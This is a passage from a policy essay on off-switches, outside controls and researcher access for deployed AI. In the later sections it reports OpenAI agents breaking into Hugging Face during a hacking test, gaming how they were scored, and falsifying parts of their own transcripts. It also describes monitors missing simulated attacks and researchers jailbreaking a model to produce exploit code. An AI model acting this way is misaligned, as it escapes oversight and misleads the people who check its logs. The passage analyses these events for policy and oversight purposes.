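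One argument against neutrality is that customers can already switch. In 2023 OpenAI had half of the spending on model APIs. By the end of 2025 it had 27%, Anthropic had 40% and Google had 21%, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Windsurf turned to Gemini within days and OpenCode turned to OpenAI, whereas Bell's customers had no other provider to turn to.

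Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a company with the best model can do lasting damage to its customers even if its lead is short. They call this a "serial monopoly". Windsurf's experience partly supports them, as some users left for competitors after it lost access to Claude. But most of the harm came from Windsurf having so little time to adjust. Requiring several months' notice would have protected those users without making Anthropic supply a competitor indefinitely.

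Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also weaken the case for a rule. A company that runs one on its own computers can add any client, filter or off-switch it likes, and no provider can disconnect the company. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that these models offer an alternative and that the gap in quality may have narrowed, but point out that some have licences that could discriminate between users. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, so this option suits companies better than families.

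The other objection is that businesses can normally choose their customers. When computing is scarce, some customers have to wait, and Anthropic had an understandable reason to put OpenAI last. A neutrality rule could force a company to help its strongest competitor improve. The objection is weaker when the customer is not a competitor, such as a hospital that connects Claude to its own monitoring software.

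A neutrality rule would in any case do little to help a parent who wants an outside company to monitor a child's ChatGPT account. It would stop OpenAI from favouring one safety company over another, but OpenAI could comply by refusing them all, unless its own parental controls counted as a competing product.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In a parallel dispute, the AI agent is itself the attachment, and the online shop Amazon objects to it. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. The browser itself connects to Amazon, from the user's own computer (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

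Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and within a day Perplexity released a version that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud, mainly under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping and Perplexity refused to stop.

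Amazon relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit had held that Facebook could shut Power Ventures out even though users had willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On March 9, 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused that order about a week later.

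On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The fraud law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without permission, and Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who used an agent. Smith added that the order "would impair consumer choice".

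The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" and the facts about Comet, but it should help people who make browser filters. An extension that reads a chatbot's replies after they appear on the user's screen works much as Comet does, so its maker has a good defence against a hacking claim. But a safety company whose own servers sign in to a child's account looks more like Power Ventures.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the decision left website owners and the public exposed to the "rogue actions" of agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on September 10.

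Amazon made more specific complaints when it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on September 20. It said that Muse did not identify itself, seemed to store customers' passwords, and skipped the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

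These complaints deserve different answers. If stored passwords were stolen, many customers and sellers could be defrauded, so Amazon can reasonably ask for proof that they are stored safely. It could also require agents to identify themselves so that it can trace a misbehaving one. But a customer who misses Amazon's recommendations harms nobody else. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other agents out, because it offers its own shopping assistants.

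The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. People who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violated the conditions the user had accepted. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asked whether shops might now sue the users themselves. The decision protects Perplexity by treating the customer as the one who enters the site, which also makes the customer the obvious one to blame for breaking the site's rules.

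## Who can switch a deployed AI off, 2024 to 2026

Amazon's block on Muse kept the agent out of one shop, but Meta's customers could still use it elsewhere. Stopping an AI service can mean stopping a single reply, a running agent, the agent's access to accounts, an AI feature inside another product, or a model for every customer, and different people control each of these.

### From one reply to a whole model

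Users already have the most limited kind of off-switch, a button in chat apps that stops a reply. A filter in a browser extension or a deployer's gateway can stop replies automatically.

If an agent's client runs on the user's computer, the user can use its stop command or, if that fails, close the program through the operating system. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, closing the app may not stop it, and the user depends on whatever stop button the provider supplies. Deployers can buy finer controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account.

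A company that builds AI into a word processor or messaging app decides whether the feature has an off setting. In an office, the administrator may control that setting for everyone. A user without such a setting can ignore the feature but may not be able to stop it from reading a document. Blocking the feature on a network may block the whole product, as with Snapchat's My AI.

Only the provider can readily withdraw a model from all its customers, although a public authority may be able to order it to. Users cannot add a switch that does this, and they should not be able to, since one customer could then end the service for everyone else. Nobody can switch off every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so withholding the licence could stop those copies too. It acknowledged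 that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against attack and that countries would have to coordinate.

### Taking away an agent's credentials

An agent uses a credential to access a mailbox or a bank account. The credential may be a password, an API key or an access token, which is a code that the service issues when the user grants permission. The owner of a mailbox can cancel the token with the mail service, which will then reject the agent's next attempt to read or send a message. The AI provider doesn't have to cooperate, and the agent can't override the rejection, because the model has no part in the decision. MuleSoft's product also blocks the credentials that a halted agent needs.

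Cancelling an agent's permission to use an account is probably the most useful off-switch an ordinary user can have, but the agent itself keeps running. It may continue to use computing time that the user pays for, and it can still use any other credential it holds. Cancelling the permission does not recall messages the agent has sent or delete files it has copied. If the agent has scheduled a payment or set the mailbox to forward messages to another address, the bank or mail service will still carry out those instructions. Some services also keep accepting the agent's token until it expires, perhaps an hour after the owner cancels the permission.

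The owner therefore needs a list of every credential the agent has. If the agent has its own credentials, the owner can cancel them all without locking himself out. An agent that works in a browser where the owner is already signed in has no separate credential to cancel, so the owner has to end his own sessions too.

### The European rules on stopping

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for stopping an AI system between its provider and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

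Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who needs a manager's approval to press the stop button would not meet that standard. If an organisation has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the responsible public authority.

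A system usually counts as high-risk because of what people use it for. The Act lists uses such as hiring, grading students, judging creditworthiness, policing and running critical infrastructure. It also covers AI used as a safety component of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not on the list. If a company builds a hiring tool on Claude and sells it under its own name, that company, not Anthropic, is the provider of the high-risk system and has to build the stop button.

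Neither article gives anyone the right to attach their own off-switch. The provider may leave some oversight measures for the deployer to put in place, but the provider identifies those measures. Article 26 does not help parents either, because the Act does not treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Separately, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

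### Emergency directions to driverless cars

California lets officials on the street direct an AI system that someone else runs. In 2023, San Francisco firefighters complained that driverless cars blocked their engines and drove into emergency scenes. In 2024 the state passed Assembly Bill 1777, and its requirements for driverless cars began on July 1, 2026. Manufacturers must keep an emergency telephone line open and equip each car with a device that lets a nearby official talk to a remote operator. An official may also send the company an "emergency geofencing message" marking an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

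The officials decide where the cars may not go, but they never connect to the cars' software. This arrangement is safer than giving thousands of police officers and firefighters a remote control that somebody could steal. Its drawback is that it depends on the company responding quickly, even in a disaster that affects hundreds of its cars at once.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, before the duties began, showed that a driverless car can stop without being in a safe state. Many cars run by Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed and held up other drivers. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes send staff a request to confirm what to do at a dead light, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. It therefore makes sense that California chose an order to leave or avoid an area instead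 of an order to halt.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a Commerce Department letter barring access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

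The Commerce Department used export law, which lets it impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the department's letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

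Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had advised for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sends a question and gets an answer without receiving the model. It also notes that the military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought that the legal framework was at least plausible but that the order lacked standards.

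The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

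Attacks on other people's computers are a public detriment, so the government had good reason for concern. It is less clear that withdrawing Fable reduced the danger, because if Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have got the same help from models that stayed on sale. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government did little to rebut it. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported.

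On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research.

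It is hard to tell which of these promises were conditions of the models' return. Anthropic called them commitments, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

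Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the Commerce Department had the power it used. Under Part 68, even a telephone company cutting off a dangerous device had to give the customer a chance to fix it and tell them how to complain.

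### A proposal for a standing shutdown power

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the government had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. On July 23 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million, and that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

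These companies would have to be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, end all users' access, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a company to act only after finding that one of the listed incidents had occurred. These include a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its activity from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have to notify users of the order where practicable. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request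 would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit.

The bill's procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because a jailbreak found by researchers is not on its list. But it would not repeal the export law that the Commerce Department relied on, so the government could still bypass the new procedure.

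The list also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which causes trouble in the case that immediately preceded the bill. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside the test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Excluding misbehaviour in a sealed laboratory is sensible, but the exclusion should end when an agent gets into someone else's computers.

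In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended. In September, Senator John Kennedy had planned his own kill-switch bill, but there was no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The Pentagon's objection to the provider's control

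The Pentagon, by contrast, worried that its supplier, Anthropic, had too much control. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

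On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. In court, however, the Justice Department accepted that contractors could still use Claude in work for customers other than the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

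The Pentagon has some reason for concern. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change, restrict or withdraw it, and Anthropic disabled Fable within hours of the June order. An army needs its software to keep working throughout an operation. But a customer with this concern can ordinarily buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer made that argument at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and added that the law required the Pentagon to try less intrusive measures first.

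The government had made two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

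The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to that argument and upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, so Anthropic remained a designated risk under one of the two laws.

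A contract could address much of the Pentagon's concern by requiring the provider to give notice before it changes or withdraws a model. The Pentagon could also insist on running a copy on its own computers. The provider could then no longer switch that copy off, or step in if the model began to do serious harm.

### What can go wrong with an off-switch

An automatic switch can work only as well as the monitor that triggers it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts its staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a harmless agent will be paused if they cannot decide in time. That is a reasonable default for an agent that might be attacking another company, but a poor one for an agent that handles hospital admissions.

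Monitors also miss attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 of them every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. A person therefore needs to be able to switch the AI off without waiting for an alarm.

Intruders are a danger too, because a switch that stops every agent in a company is valuable to anyone who wants to stop the company. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares Lieu's bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The comparison is only partly fair, because providers can already turn their models off, and the bill would have the government send an order to the company rather than operate the switch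 itself.

The risk is greater for switches that outsiders add, because each new holder has a login that someone can steal. Limiting what each login can stop would reduce the damage from a theft. A parent's switch needs to work only on one child's account, and a company could require two people to approve shutting down all its agents.

Stopping can also leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, copying each one and then deleting the original. If someone stops it after 6,000, the company has two incomplete databases, and staff may not know which one to use. If the agent instead copies every record before deleting any, stopping it during the copying leaves the old database complete.

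An outside switch that simply closes the program cannot distinguish these situations, but the client can if its developer has marked the points where the agent may safely stop and the client logs the remaining work. The switch could then offer one command to stop at the next safe point and another to stop at once, for when the agent is doing more harm than a half-finished task would.

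## Monitoring by outside researchers and evaluators, 2021 to 2026

People have to know that something is wrong before they can use an off-switch, and outside researchers often discover the problem. Researchers monitor the service itself to learn what it shows or tells its users in general, whereas parents and employers monitor particular people. Researchers' access often depends on the company they are studying, as a group at New York University found when it examined political advertising on Facebook.

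### The Ad Observatory

Facebook keeps a public archive of political advertisements, but New York University's Ad Observatory project also wanted to know whom the advertisers were trying to reach. It built Ad Observer, an extension that volunteers added to their browsers. The extension copied the advertisements that Facebook and YouTube showed each volunteer, along with information about how the advertisers had targeted them, and sent it all to the researchers.

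Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, told a congressional subcommittee that 16,000 volunteers had taken part (*Testimony of Laura Edelson*, 2021). Their data showed that Facebook's archive lacked more than 100,000 political advertisements. Facebook had deliberately left out some categories, such as advertisements bought by organisations it classed as news publishers.

Facebook warned the researchers in summer 2020 that the extension would break its terms of service, and in October gave the researchers 45 days to stop collecting data. On August 3, 2021, it disabled their accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and profile links, including data about people who had not installed it or agreed to the collection.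 He added that Facebook had acted in line with the privacy programme that an FTC order required.

After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook had good reason to worry about software that collected data on people who had not installed it. But Edelson replied that these people were advertisers, whose names appear on advertisements that Facebook treats as public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and how it asked for volunteers' consent before recommending it. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* says that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends, and that volunteers could inspect what it had gathered. Mozilla was not neutral, since it supported the project, but anyone could check the code. Clark's post gave no example of a private person whose data the extension had taken.

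The FTC rejected Facebook's legal excuse within two days. Levine (2021) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, that the order did not stop Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". Facebook had by then admitted that the order did not require the suspensions. However, Levine added that the FTC did not settle individual disputes between Facebook and outsiders. The researchers were still locked out in late September.

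The suspensions cut off the team's approved connection to Facebook's advertising archive and its approved access to CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts. The extension kept running because it was in the volunteers' browsers. Facebook had thus punished the team for unapproved monitoring by withdrawing data it had agreed to provide, which gives any researcher who relies on a company's data a reason not to annoy the company.

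Clark pointed out that the team had declined Facebook's offer of more comprehensive data on the targeting of election advertisements. The team might have answered many questions about targeting with those data, but they would have been a poor check on Facebook's own records because Facebook would have chosen what to include.

### How account bans deter testing

Outside researchers normally cannot see what a chatbot tells other people, because the conversations are private, so most open an account and question the model themselves. Some ask ordinary questions, such as how to register to vote, and check the answers. Others try to provoke harmful answers to test the safeguards, a practice known as red teaming.

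Unlike a parent who adds a filter, a red-teamer tries to get past the provider's safeguards. Providers' terms generally prohibit this, and a provider may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal at first.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at four of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

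A researcher who loses an account also loses the means to do other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose less sensitive tests or share their results only with close contacts. Others prefer models such as Meta's Llama 2 because they can download them and test them on their own computers without risking an account. This evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre, the coauthors and their colleagues. It leaves out people who never started this kind of research, so it can't show how much research the bans prevented.

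Several companies had already promised not to act against people who looked for security flaws in good faith. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. The FCC had objected to the same kind of rule in its 1947 report on telephone recorders.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its published rules on matters such as protecting users' privacy and when to disclose a flaw. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. To do this, it could let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

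Anyone could claim to be a researcher, including a criminal. The authors answer that protection would depend on what the person had done, which a court could examine afterwards. That works for lawsuits, because the company can wait for the facts before it sues. It works less well for account suspensions, because the company has to decide at once whether to cut off someone who appears to be extracting dangerous material. Vouching for researchers in advance would make that decision easier, but it favours people at well-known institutions, so an independent artist would have to rely on the appeal.

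Many of the same researchers returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises. They repeated the call for safe harbours and proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. They also wanted a Disclosure Coordination Center to keep a public record of known flaws and how developers had responded. A flaw in one model often exists in others, so a report sent to one company may leave users of the other models exposed.

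The group has since built part of this system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can prepare one report for several developers and incident databases. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. The authors consulted Anthropic and Google while designing it. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

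Companies have only partly adopted safe harbours. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its existing promise to include "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it unclear exactly what this covered. In their comparison, they also credit Cohere, which sells models to businesses, with a safe harbour.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which any company can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service. The company also promises not to sue researchers for bypassing its protective measures, and to confirm their good faith if someone else sues them. It does not expressly promise to restore suspended accounts, so researchers are better protected against lawsuits than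 against losing access. The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a deployer that builds a product on Claude could authorise tests of its own product, but not of Anthropic's systems.

The two largest providers have kept more control over who tests their models. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to hire for each test, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic protects people who test its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asks them to coordinate with the company before publishing. OpenAI became more open in March 2026, when it launched the Safety Bug Bounty, a public reward programme for safety problems that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

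### The copyright exemption

American researchers also asked the government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. A petition filed in 2023 proposed an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and the proposal grew to cover other research into whether the models are trustworthy.

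The Copyright Office advised against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed that advice. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better able to help.

This reasoning disappointed researchers, but it was right about the practical problem. An exemption would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit, but the provider could still have closed the researcher's account. Eric Goldman had made the same point about Ethan Zuckerman's suit against Meta.

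### Access by right in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as those to elections or children.

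If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to supply the data. The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the order, and it may do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The company must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. A separate rule requires companies to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on their services.

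These rules address two of the problems in the Ad Observatory case, because the company does not choose the researcher and a regulator can impose fines instead of only sending a letter. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 applies less clearly to chatbots. A chatbot normally sends its answer to one person, so it does not fit the Act's definition of an online platform, which spreads users' content to the public. ChatGPT's search function fits the definition of a search engine more closely. OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. A designation might still not cover conversations in which ChatGPT did not search the web.

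A chatbot inside a designated platform is easier to cover. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of the chatbot Grok, so researchers could reasonably ask X for data on the risks Grok creates on the platform. The rule on public data would help less, because most chatbot conversations are not public.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should get deep access, including to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. A company can skip the assessment if it has shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. This is better than relying on goodwill,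 but the company still arranges the evaluation, so researchers it doesn't want have no right to take part.

### What invited outsiders saw at OpenAI

Researchers invited by a company can get far more access than an ordinary account gives them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

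OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. From these, they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying more to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test than to steal the answers. Nobody could have learned this by questioning the model through a normal account.

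The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so anyone who monitors agents by reading their logs may be misled. An outside monitor would be more reliable if it kept its own record where the agent could not change it.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and a period ending on July 13. It excluded a later break-in at its own systems, earlier incidents during training, and its plans for preventing another attack. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either.

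OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for their analysis. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

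Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call an inquiry like *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* independent. One wanted investigators with the powers of the federal agency that examines plane crashes. Others noted that the team had relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that its descriptions of the agents' misconduct were sometimes too lenient.

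The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control over the questions. But it invited the team back twice when the first data proved incomplete, and the report contains much that embarrasses the company. The report is useful evidence about the days it covers, but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI's agents behave in general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for broader inquiries into whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies would work. These inquiries could take weeks or months.

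### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has asked METR to check the company's reasoning as well as its models' behaviour. In 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports. One covered the risk that a model might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and later a revised draft, and METR (2026) published a review of each. The other report covered the risk from models that automate AI research. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on how the two differed, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed.

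In August 2026 Anthropic published a new 186-page Risk Report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one of the three dangers the report covers is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and the consequences could be severe. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from such misalignment was low as of July.

METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

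Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot inspect.

Access by invitation therefore suits questions that require a company's secrets, but a legal right of access works better when the company doesn't want a question investigated. Article 40 gives researchers that right for large platforms, but American law has no equivalent for chatbots. A regulator could combine the two approaches by choosing the investigators and questions itself and letting the company object only to the release of specific secrets.

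### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can also ask users for their conversations, much as the Ad Observatory asked for advertisements. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues collected about a million conversations by offering free use of ChatGPT, through their own website, to people who agreed to be recorded. Donated conversations show what a model tells people who are not trying to test it, but people who accept being recorded in return for free access probably ask about different things than a teenager using a chatbot alone at night.

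ChatGPT users can download their history and donate it to researchers without using a program that extracts text from their accounts. In Europe, data-protection law also entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The provider can see that someone has requested a copy, but it does not choose which researcher receives it.

The donor can consent only for himself, however, and conversations often contain details about other people. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues examined conversations, some of them from *WildChat*, and found identifying information in 48% of the translation requests. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation may reveal the writer's name, illness or debts. Facebook's complaint about people who had not agreed was weak when those people were advertisers, but it is strong when they are people mentioned in someone else's conversation.

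The FCC's warning tone could protect a caller because he was on the line to hear it. The writer of the letter isn't present and will probably never know about the donation, so the researchers have to protect him another way. Software on the donor's computer can remove names before the donor sends anything, and the donor can then check the text and withhold whole conversations. Removing names is not always enough, because a description of a small town's only doctor still identifies her. Researchers should keep the most sensitive conversations in a secure archive and publish only their findings, though this makes their work harder for others to check.

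## Testing the claims of harm, and what registration of AI controls would require

Companies that refuse outside controls nearly always cite some harm, and in the telephone and platform disputes these claims ranged from sound to baseless. No court or agency combined the telephone rulings into a single test for telling them apart, but together they suggest four questions:

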